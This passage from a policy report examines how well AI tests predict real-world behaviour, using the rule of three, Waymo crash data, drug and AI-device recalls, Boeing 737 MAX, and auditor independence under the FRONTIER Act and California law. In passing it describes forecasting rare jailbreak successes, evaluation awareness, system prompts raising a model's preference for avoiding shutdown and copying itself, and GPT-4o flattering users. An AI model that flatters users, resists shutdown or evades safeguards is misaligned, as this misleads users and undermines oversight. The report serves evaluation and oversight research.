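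Epoch had a smaller success with a basic chart-making task. Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped the task from their tests. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Performance in use was easy to predict from the test because the test and the job were almost identical.

### Making tests more like use

Developers can narrow the evaluation gap by basing tests on how people use their systems. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, recommend starting with the steps a particular user takes to reach a goal. Someone who checks symptoms at home needs to learn if they require urgent care, while a doctor who summarizes a patient's notes mainly needs the summary to be accurate. A single medical exam score can't show whether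 a system does both well.

They also suggest silent trials before a wide release, in which the AI works on real cases but nobody acts on its answers. A company could run its prescription chatbot this way on every renewal request for a month and compare its decisions with those of pharmacists. This would be a much better test than exam questions of whether the chatbot catches dangerous drug combinations. But a silent trial can't test whether patients will understand the chatbot's questions or follow its advice, which is where the British participants had trouble.

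Finding out whether test results predict behavior in use takes a trial with users, which can be fairly quick. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinicians to provide care with or without a language model. The researchers gathered 9,347 visits for their main analysis in less than three months. The model cost about four cents per patient, although the staff and follow-up would have cost much more.

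Testing models on real conversations can also reduce evaluation awareness. In December 2025, OpenAI described removing identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations and having a new model write the next reply. These conversations came from ordinary use, so they have few of the features that reveal a test. The method works best for a new version of an existing product. It is less useful for a first release, when there are no past conversations, or for an agent whose actions would have changed what happened next.

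Tests can also use work that somebody has paid for. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt freelance projects, and people compare the results with a professional's work. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, though leading models were doing very well on exams. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 that November. These scores are much easier to interpret than exam results, but they don't show how an agent would deal with a client who kept changing the instructions.

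### Whether AI needs a causal theory

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that better test design alone wouldn't make test results a reliable guide to behavior in use. Engineers know which factors determine how a car holds up in a crash, such as its speed and construction, so if a car withstands a crash at 100 kilometers per hour, they can expect it to withstand one at a lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model's input determines its output. Testers therefore can't tell which untested situations are similar to the ones they tested, or reliably limit the risk in those that aren't. The paper concludes that benchmarks can't support regulatory approval without major advances in understanding how AI models work.

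Researchers ran an experiment to show how easily safety scores change. They took 160 requests that a safe model should refuse, on subjects such as drug smuggling and suicide, and wrote 20 versions of each. The versions asked for the same thing but differed in details such as capital letters and introductory wording. The researchers gave all of them to 11 fairly small language models, which produced 35,200 responses. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5% depending on the version, and for one it varied by as much as 20%.

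This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a single score. But the experiment only compared one set of test questions with another and didn't measure what happened with real users, so it doesn't show that tests can't predict behavior in use. Testers could also address part of the problem by trying many wordings and reporting the worst result.

The broader argument is too strong, because a good forecast doesn't require a causal theory. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. The Danish researchers didn't need a theory of how their software recognized cancer, because they had tested it on a large sample of the kind of scans it would later read. A causal theory also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Engineers understood diesel engines very well, but official tests still failed to predict what Volkswagen's cars would emit on the road.

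Stanovsky and colleagues' argument is stronger when conditions change. Without a causal theory, a result from one hospital is weak evidence about another with different patients, and a test of a chatbot alone is weak evidence about how it will perform with a worried user, so developers have to gather new evidence for each important difference. This is a good argument against a certificate that covers every use of a model, but a weaker one against giving limited credit for a trial in the setting where people will use the model.

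They propose safeguards that do not rely on benchmarks. For lower-risk uses, such as summarizing text, companies would give users clear warnings. For high-risk uses, such as diagnosis and self-driving cars, a human would have to stay involved, and auditors would examine what the system did in practice. Applied strictly, the requirement for human involvement would rule out Waymo's driverless taxis despite their good record.

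Keeping a human involved isn't always enough. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI's help than without it, and did worse than the AI alone in both cases. A hospital that relies on radiologists to catch the software's mistakes should therefore test the two together.

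## What a test can show about rare failures and later versions

A test can closely resemble real use and still not show how often the system fails in ways too rare to appear in the test, or how the next version will behave.

### The rule of three

If a prescription chatbot handles 10,000 test requests without a serious error, its true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error might not have come up. Statisticians estimate how high the rate could be with a shortcut called the rule of three.

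If the chatbot fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance that it gets one request right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets *n* independent requests right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

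*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, tests would find this few failures less than 5% of the time.

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million uses a day could fail up to 30,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests, and the chatbot could still fail up to 100 times a day. That would matter much more if it were recommending dangerous drug combinations than if it were formatting answers badly.

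If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need 4.7 million tests, with no second failure, to show the same one-in-a-million rate.

### When clean tests count for less

The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If a company writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, it has 10,000 tests. But if a failure depends on the scenario and not the wording, the tests count as only about 100 independent ones, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

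The bound also holds only if graders notice every failure. If they miss half, it doubles to 6/*n*. A clean result is much weaker evidence if the company found failures, fixed them and reran the same tests, because it has adjusted the system to pass those particular tests.

Most importantly, the tests have to be a random sample of real use. That is a reasonable goal for ordinary patients, but attackers don't choose their requests at random. Suppose one request in 10 million gets past a chatbot's safeguards. With 100 million ordinary uses a day, that would happen about ten times a day. But an attacker who finds one of these requests can use it repeatedly and post it online for others to use. The failure rate that testers measured, though correct, would then no longer describe how often the safeguards fail.

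It makes more sense to measure a safeguard against attackers by the effort needed to defeat it, such as how many attempts or hours of expert work it takes to get the first harmful answer. This measure can't be converted into a daily number of failures, but it is closer to what a regulator needs to know.

### Self-driving cars

In the classic calculation of this kind, *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. American crashes were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

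That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars killed people 20% less often than human drivers do, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of showing the difference, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. For a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot programs, and regulations that would change as evidence came in, an approach much like risk-proportionate control.

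Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its figures imply about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. That distance is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's test, but the figures don't complete the test because they count deaths and serious injuries together.

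Waymo's results for individual cities are a good illustration of the rule of three. Its cars had no serious crashes in three of them:

| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | About 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | About 15% |

The Los Angeles record is very strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers there. Ordinary drivers would have a reasonable chance of matching the Atlanta record by luck, even though it looks just as good. As a rough guide, a clean record becomes convincing once an average driver would have had at least three crashes over the same distance.

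Independent research supports the overall result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was small, the cars' crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

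These results apply to the places and conditions where the cars drove. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, and its human benchmarks leave out freeways, which its cars now use. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV trying to get around a Waymo hit a pickup truck.

In January 2026, Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was still open. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in their current cities, as measured by injuries, but Zipper still has a point about deaths. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would die over that distance with human drivers, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo's total through March was just over 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026), so its cars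 are adding about 50 million miles every three months. At that pace, they would take more than 50 years to reach 11 billion miles.

### Learning more from fewer tests

Testers can reduce the number of tests they need by counting milder failures, which happen more often. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a car needs only 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that it causes injuries no more often than they do. This helps if mild and severe failures have the same causes. A car that rarely injures anyone probably rarely kills anyone, but a chatbot's spelling mistakes are little help in predicting whether it would help someone make a poison.

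Another approach is to concentrate on the cases most likely to go wrong. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's renewals are for warfarin, and the company tests 3,000 of those without an error. The error rate for warfarin is then below 0.1%, so warfarin errors affect fewer than one in 100,000 of all renewals. Showing that with randomly chosen renewals would take 300,000 error-free tests. But the company has to know in advance which drugs are dangerous, and the 3,000 tests would not detect a problem with a drug nobody thought to worry about.

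A newer method, described in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), uses near misses. A language model can respond differently each time it gets the same request. It might refuse a request for instructions to make chlorine gas 9,999 times and comply once. A normal test, which asks once, would almost certainly record a pass. If researchers instead measure the probability of a harmful answer, they can see that some requests came much closer than others to getting one.

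Jones and colleagues then look at how quickly the worst probability rises as the number of requests grows. In a simplified example, the worst of 100 requests gets a harmful answer once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 gets one once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. In the pattern they found, it keeps shrinking by the same proportion with every tenfold increase, to about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. So the worst of 100,000 requests should get a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, even though the testers tried only 1,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten worst requests in the sample.

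The researchers checked the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 requests for each. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% in one setting, where they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average request.

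A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some estimates were off by much more. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, although the largest errors were mostly for tiny probabilities. Still, these estimates are much more informative than "no failures in 900 tests", which by the rule of three only puts the failure rate below 0.33%.

The experiments also showed that a model can be risky overall even if no single request is likely to get a harmful answer. If each request has a one in 10,000 chance of getting one, someone who sends 100,000 requests will almost certainly get at least one harmful answer.

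The method's main weakness, like that of the rule of three, is that it assumes later requests will resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach after seeing what the model refuses, or users who find new purposes for the model. They also never forecast beyond about a thousand times the size of their sample, while a popular model may get billions of requests. They suggest running the forecasts on real requests after release, which would help with both problems. A company could then see the probability of a harmful answer rising before the first one appeared.

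Someone with enough access to a model can calculate the probability of a particular answer directly, but other testers have to ask the same question hundreds of times, which may be expensive. This is a good reason for a law that relies on outside assessment to require that assessors get more than ordinary customer access.

### When the system changes

All of these methods assume that the system stays the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Derek Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini as saying that the self-driving calculation works only if neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

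AI products change often. If a company updates its prescription chatbot every month and the chatbot handles 400 renewals a week, each version handles only about 1,700 renewals before the next one replaces it. Even if none of those renewals went wrong, the error rate could be as high as 0.17%. The company can combine the records of several versions, but only by assuming that the updates didn't make anything worse, which is what it needs to find out.

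Developers often change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. This can also change behavior they didn't intend to affect. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which making chatbots sound warmer also made them more likely to give unsafe medical advice. Repeating the original benchmark would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o also passed its tests before users noticed that the model was flattering them.

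New instructions can change how a model behaves even if the model itself stays the same. Companies that build on a general-purpose model usually give it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as to act as a cheerful sales assistant or a cautious nurse. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts and measured how they affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. For questions where no prompt in a small sample made the model favor the bad option, they forecast the highest probability of that option across a much larger set of prompts. These forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average, which is accurate enough for a useful warning but not for certifying that every prompt a customer might write is safe.

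Giving an AI system a new tool can make its existing errors more harmful. When a chatbot can only suggest a refill, a pharmacist may catch its error. If the company later lets it send orders directly, many more patients may take the wrong drug even if its error rate stays the same.

Developers may also underestimate changes that look minor. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, for example, was a change to configuration files. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, it cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

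The same review recommends that a safety case specify exactly which system it covers, including whether "the model" includes its memory, tools and guardrails. It should also state how long its conclusion holds and what evidence would invalidate it. The review notes that when a model stays below Google DeepMind's alert threshold, the company assumes the models it develops before the next round of tests won't reach the dangerous level either. This saves a lot of testing, but it is safe only if the gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level is larger than the progress the company makes between tests. When progress speeds up, the company has to widen the gap or test more often.

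### A duty to reassess

The law can require a new assessment whenever a system changes enough. The EU AI Act does this for high-risk systems after a "substantial modification". The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report in similar circumstances, and its U.S. House text gives examples such as adding a feature, allowing a new kind of fine-tuning or releasing a model's parameters.

It is hard to decide which changes count as substantial. The FRONTIER Act's definition is partly circular, since a change is substantial only if it makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill requires the Commerce Department to write clearer criteria within 180 days. Until those exist, the developer mostly has to judge for itself, and it saves time and money by deciding that a change is not substantial.

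A company can also make a large change in small steps. Suppose the rules allow an update without reassessment if it lowers a chatbot's accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Ten such updates could lower it by two points without any of them breaking the rule. Comparing each update with the last assessed version, rather than the version it replaces, would prevent this.

Waiting for reassessment can also delay safety fixes. If a company discovers a way around its chatbot's safeguards on Monday, patients are better off if it releases a fix on Tuesday than if it waits a month for an assessor. A sensible rule would let urgent fixes go out immediately and require the full assessment soon afterwards.

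Comparing versions directly can greatly reduce the work of assessing an update. A company could run the old and new versions of its chatbot on 100,000 past renewal requests. If they made the same decision in 99,000 cases, pharmacists would need to review only the other 1,000 to find out whether the update was an improvement. This review would not reveal mistakes that the two versions shared, so the method works only if the old version was properly assessed.

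### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's predetermined change control plans avoid much of the argument about which changes count as substantial, because the company and the agency settle it in advance. The company has to describe the planned updates, explain how it will test them, and assess their benefits and risks. A change outside the plan may still need its own review.

For a prescription chatbot, a plan might allow the company to add newly approved drugs and retrain the software that checks for dangerous combinations. Before each update, the company would have to test the new version on 5,000 known cases and show that it caught every dangerous combination the old one did. Under the same plan, the company could not extend the chatbot to treating children or writing new prescriptions.

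A plan like this would probably have stopped the faulty update in the warfarin case before any patient was hurt, because warfarin and common antibiotics would be among the first cases on the list.

But the tests in a plan have the same statistical limits as any others. By the rule of three, 5,000 clean cases are consistent with an error rate of up to 0.06%, even if the cases are a perfect sample of real use. A plan therefore works best if the company also measures what happens after each update. Such monitoring may be uncommon, since *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release.

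Companies also can't plan for changes they don't foresee or control. Many medical chatbots run on a general-purpose model from another developer, which may replace it every few months. The chatbot company can't predict what the next model will be like, and its 5,000 cases cover only the problems it had with the old one. If the contract specified a particular version, the company would have time to test the replacement, but developers eventually stop supporting old models. Replacing the underlying model should therefore usually require a new review, even if the new model scores better.

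## Whether the testers are independent

Someone has to decide whether an update needs a new review, which failures count as serious, and when a safeguard is good enough. A law that relaxes oversight for systems that pass a test relies on those judgments, which may be poor if the tester gains from a good result or can't see the whole system.

### What developers test and publish

A developer that tests its own model usually wants to release it. Williams and Scurrell argue that companies therefore design tests to confirm that a model is ready to launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. They add that internal red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who may not think of the ways a chatbot could mislead a child or a confused elderly patient.

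That claim rests on argument rather than measurement, but companies' published reports give it some support. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman examined what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about dangerous capabilities. Their models often did well on tests of biology and hacking, and the companies usually didn't explain why they considered those results safe. They may have had good reasons that they didn't publish, but outsiders couldn't check them.

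A company can also run many tests and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on a public ranking before it released Llama 4. The ranking measures which answers people prefer, not safety, but the same trick would work on a safety test with noisy results.

Few companies promise independent internal checks of this work. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 developers they studied a score of zero for internal audit.

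### Who chooses and pays the certifier

Hiring an outside certifier helps, but a certifier that depends on its clients may not want to fail them. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, calls letting developers pick their own safety auditors a conflict of interest. The FRONTIER Act would let developers pick, but only from a list of licensed IVOs.

King thinks competition will keep these organizations honest, because each will have a track record and no developer wants an assessor known for being slow or incompetent. Developers do have reason to avoid such assessors, but they may also want to avoid strict ones. The threat of losing a license is a better safeguard, provided the government notices bad work.

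Even if no certifier is lenient, a company that can try several may get an unsafe system approved. Suppose an unsafe chatbot has a 20% chance of passing any one certifier's test. If its maker can try five certifiers, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Requiring the company to report every attempt to the regulator would make it much harder to get approval this way.

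There is little evidence yet on how AI certifiers behave, because so few exist. Industry groups told California legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 813. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher.

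For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. Smoke is easier to measure than the quality of an AI company's safeguards, so catching a lenient AI certifier would probably be harder.

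AI testers can have financial ties to the developers whose models they test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built by Epoch AI, and had access to most of its problems. Epoch's contract kept it from disclosing this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, reporting a score above 25%. Epoch still published a lower score, about 10%, after testing the released version of o3 in April 2025. The two tests used different versions of the model and probably different amounts of computing power, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, but customers were getting the version that scored about 10%.

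Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become a certifier, tries to avoid such ties and says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. It would still have to decide who paid for its certificates.

### Time and access

An honest tester can miss a lot if it has to hurry. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for some safety tests, after allowing months for GPT-4. That spring, METR said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time with simple tools, and expected that more effort would get better performance from the model.

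METR got better access to GPT-5 a few months later, when OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning. But METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its report. Even if they changed nothing, a tester who needs the developer's approval has a reason to soften its report. Apollo Research was also short of time when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

Anthropic proposed better terms for evaluators in its June 2026 policy framework. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the framework would give them the company's unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models, and let them publish criticism as long as they protected confidential information. Anthropic also suggests government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer.

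The FRONTIER Act would legally require developers to give IVOs access. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an IVO can ask for any records, staff or systems it reasonably needs, and a developer that refuses could pay up to $1 million a day. The IVO must also describe any important limits on its access in its report. This rule is useful because a finding of no problems means much less if the tester never saw the safeguards.

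### The Boeing 737 MAX

Amodei and others want AI regulation to resemble how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft. But the FAA relies heavily on manufacturers to assess their own aircraft, and this failed badly with the 737 MAX.

The FAA lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA eventually delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

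The most important failure concerned MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing first designed it to move the horizontal stabilizer, part of the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests in 2016. The inspector general found that FAA flight test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that weren't in contact, which made it hard for anyone there to see the danger.

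According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA. The report also cited a 2016 company survey of employees who did work on the FAA's behalf. Of those who responded, 39% said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

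In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with these employees' work. Before it delegates approval of a critical design feature, the agency must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. But in 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing's reorganization still left room for retaliation, for example over pay.

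Boeing's safety testing was fairly similar to AI testing. Boeing changed MCAS, a flight-control system on the 737 MAX, after the first safety assessment, much as a developer might update a chatbot after certification. The employees who judged Boeing's work also needed Boeing's approval. Staff at an independent verification organization (IVO) would be more independent, because the developer couldn't cut their pay, though it could decline to renew the IVO's contract. Developers that test their own models without any regulator have less independent testing than Boeing had.

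The comparison with Boeing holds less well after the approval, because the approval exempted Boeing from very little. The FAA could still ground the plane, and the victims' families could still sue. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots but let the plane fly while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, it grounded the MAX, two days after China did, and kept it grounded for 20 months. Oversight in use was late, but without it there might have been a third crash. An AI certificate that removed such powers would be much more dangerous than the approval Boeing got. For open-weight models, the power to ground is already missing, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded.

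### Rules for auditors

California has set some rules for AI auditors in a law that Governor Newsom signed alongside SB 813 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From January 1, 2029, auditors must join a public registry before selling or conducting an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law.

A registered auditor can't have a financial interest or relationship likely to affect its judgment, and can't audit a system it helped to build. It can't assign anyone to an audit who worked for the client on the subject of that audit in the previous 12 months. Its report must describe any important gaps in its evidence or access. It must keep its records for 10 years and can't punish employees who report its misconduct to the state.

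These rules are sensible, but legislators weakened one of them. An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join a developer afterwards may still go easy on it. Registration also doesn't require an exam.

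| Safeguard | AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Registration, which the state can withdraw | Commerce must approve an IVO's methods and can revoke its license |
| Ban on financial ties | Covers ties likely to affect judgment | Strict ban for yearly auditors; Commerce writes the rules for IVOs |
| Fees that don't depend on results | Allows "reasonable compensation", with no explicit ban on success fees | Required for yearly auditors; not specified for IVOs |
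| Government testing | None | None required |
| Repeat audits | None required | Commerce can order a new assessment to check earlier findings |
| Liability for the tester | No special protection | Near-total immunity for IVOs |

Under both, the developer still chooses and pays its assessor. A fixed fee solves only part of this problem, because the assessor may still hope for next year's contract. Assigning assessors at random would do more, and the government could exclude those without the right expertise. Repeat audits also help, since an assessor that expects someone to check its work has a reason to be careful even if it likes the client.

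Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the new system. Boeing's survey is a good reason to give them one.

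### Immunity for licensed verifiers

*Who are independent verification organizations and what do they audit*, a guide to the June draft of the FRONTIER Act from the software company Airia, describes these organizations' protection from lawsuits as a way to bring more of them into the market.

Suppose an IVO earns $20 million a year from one developer, and each year there is a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster for which a court would make it pay $10 billion. Its expected liability is $10 million a year, half its fee, and one judgment would bankrupt it. Insurers might refuse to cover such a risk, and then only reckless organizations or those with very little money would apply to be IVOs.

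But the July text protects IVOs from much more than ruinous claims for honest mistakes. The only exception is for willful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone, so a hospital chain that lost $2 billion in property would have no claim even if the IVO had lied. Injured people also can't demand the IVO's internal documents until the court has had a chance to dismiss the case, so they may have to describe deliberate wrongdoing before they can see the evidence for it.

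The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misleading the government, but its section on verification sets fines only for developers. Commerce must revoke an IVO's license if a model the IVO verified turns out to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives the IVO a good reason to report problems, but losing its license may matter little to an IVO that has already earned years of fees and plans to close.

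The industry groups that called AI auditing virtually non-existent wanted auditors to face legal consequences for negligence. They were opposing an audit bill, so they may have deliberately chosen a standard that was hard to meet. The standard is still fair, since accountants can be sued for careless audits and still take on very large clients.

A cap on damages would be a better compromise. In Germany, an auditor of a listed company owes at most €16 million for ordinary carelessness. If the IVO in the example could lose at most $50 million, its expected liability would fall to $50,000 a year. It could probably insure against that, and the insurer would want to know how carefully it worked. Victims of a large disaster would still recover little from the IVO, so they would need to be able to sue the developer, as the July text allows.

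Weil would replace the IVO system with mandatory liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they were too lenient. This would give them a strong incentive to estimate the risk of moderate harms carefully, but a cyberattack costing hundreds of billions of dollars could exceed what they can pay, and they have little data for pricing such an event.

### What government testers can't do

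Defenders of private assessment reply that government testers have limits too. The FAA delegated work to Boeing partly because it didn't have enough engineers to do it all. King points out that CAISI has no authority to regulate, and wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI's technical staff. The June draft would have given the agency $100 million a year.

Government offices can also miss violations. New York City requires companies to get bias audits of AI hiring tools. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much.

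Speed and expertise are harder to judge. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier version of SB 813, arguing that no seven-member commission could understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. But ARI expects the FRONTIER Act's market for private assessors to take years to set up.

Politics may be the strongest reason not to rely on government alone. An administration that wants American companies to beat Chinese ones may not welcome a bad result for an American model, and one that dislikes a company may be too eager for its model to do badly. When California planned to let the governor appoint most of the commission, the advocacy group Encode asked for the legislature to choose some members, and the bill's author agreed.

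The government could use a small staff to assign private assessors, collect their fees from developers and repeat a random sample of their tests. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce order repeat assessments, but the bill doesn't require a different IVO to carry them out. It should, because an organization that missed a problem the first time may well miss it again.

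## What oversight after release catches, misses and costs

Even a careful, independent tester will miss some faults. Oversight in use is supposed to find them, but it helps only if someone finds them early enough to act. Medicine has a long record that can help us judge whether that happens.

### Approved drugs

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) tracked safety events until February 2017 among the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the strongest warning on an American drug label) and FDA announcements about new risks. They found 123 events, only three of them withdrawals, affecting 71 of the drugs (32%).

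The trials before approval were probably too small and too short to reveal many of these risks. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* describes earlier research by the same Yale group, which found that most of the main trials behind drug approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 patients has a particular side effect, it could still affect up to 0.3% of patients, or 3,000 in a million. One of the withdrawn drugs, the psoriasis treatment Raptiva, increased the risk of a rare and fatal brain infection.

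Oversight caught these problems slowly. The first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Many AI companies replace their models every few months, so oversight that slow would mostly find faults in versions nobody used any more.

Weak evidence at approval was a stronger warning sign of later safety problems than a fast review was. Accelerated approval typically relies on an indirect measure, such as tumor size, instead of survival. Drugs approved this way had safety events 2.2 times as often as other drugs. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events, perhaps because clear evidence is quick to review.

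*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69%, later had a safety action. This figure is much higher than that of Downing and colleagues, but most of the actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on the label, which their study did not count. At most 12 of the 52 drugs had a withdrawal, a boxed warning or an FDA announcement.

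All these figures count only the problems somebody found. A regulator that paid less attention would have recorded fewer events, and its drugs would have looked safer.

### Recalls of medical AI

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices had 182 recalls in total, mostly for diagnostic or measurement errors. An FDA recall can mean correcting a product, such as with a software fix, as well as removing it.

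These problems came to light much faster than those with drugs. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. But many of the faults had not been fully dealt with by the end of the study, when 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether each device's FDA summary reported any clinical validation, meaning a test on past patient data or a trial with new patients. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose summaries reported none, after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

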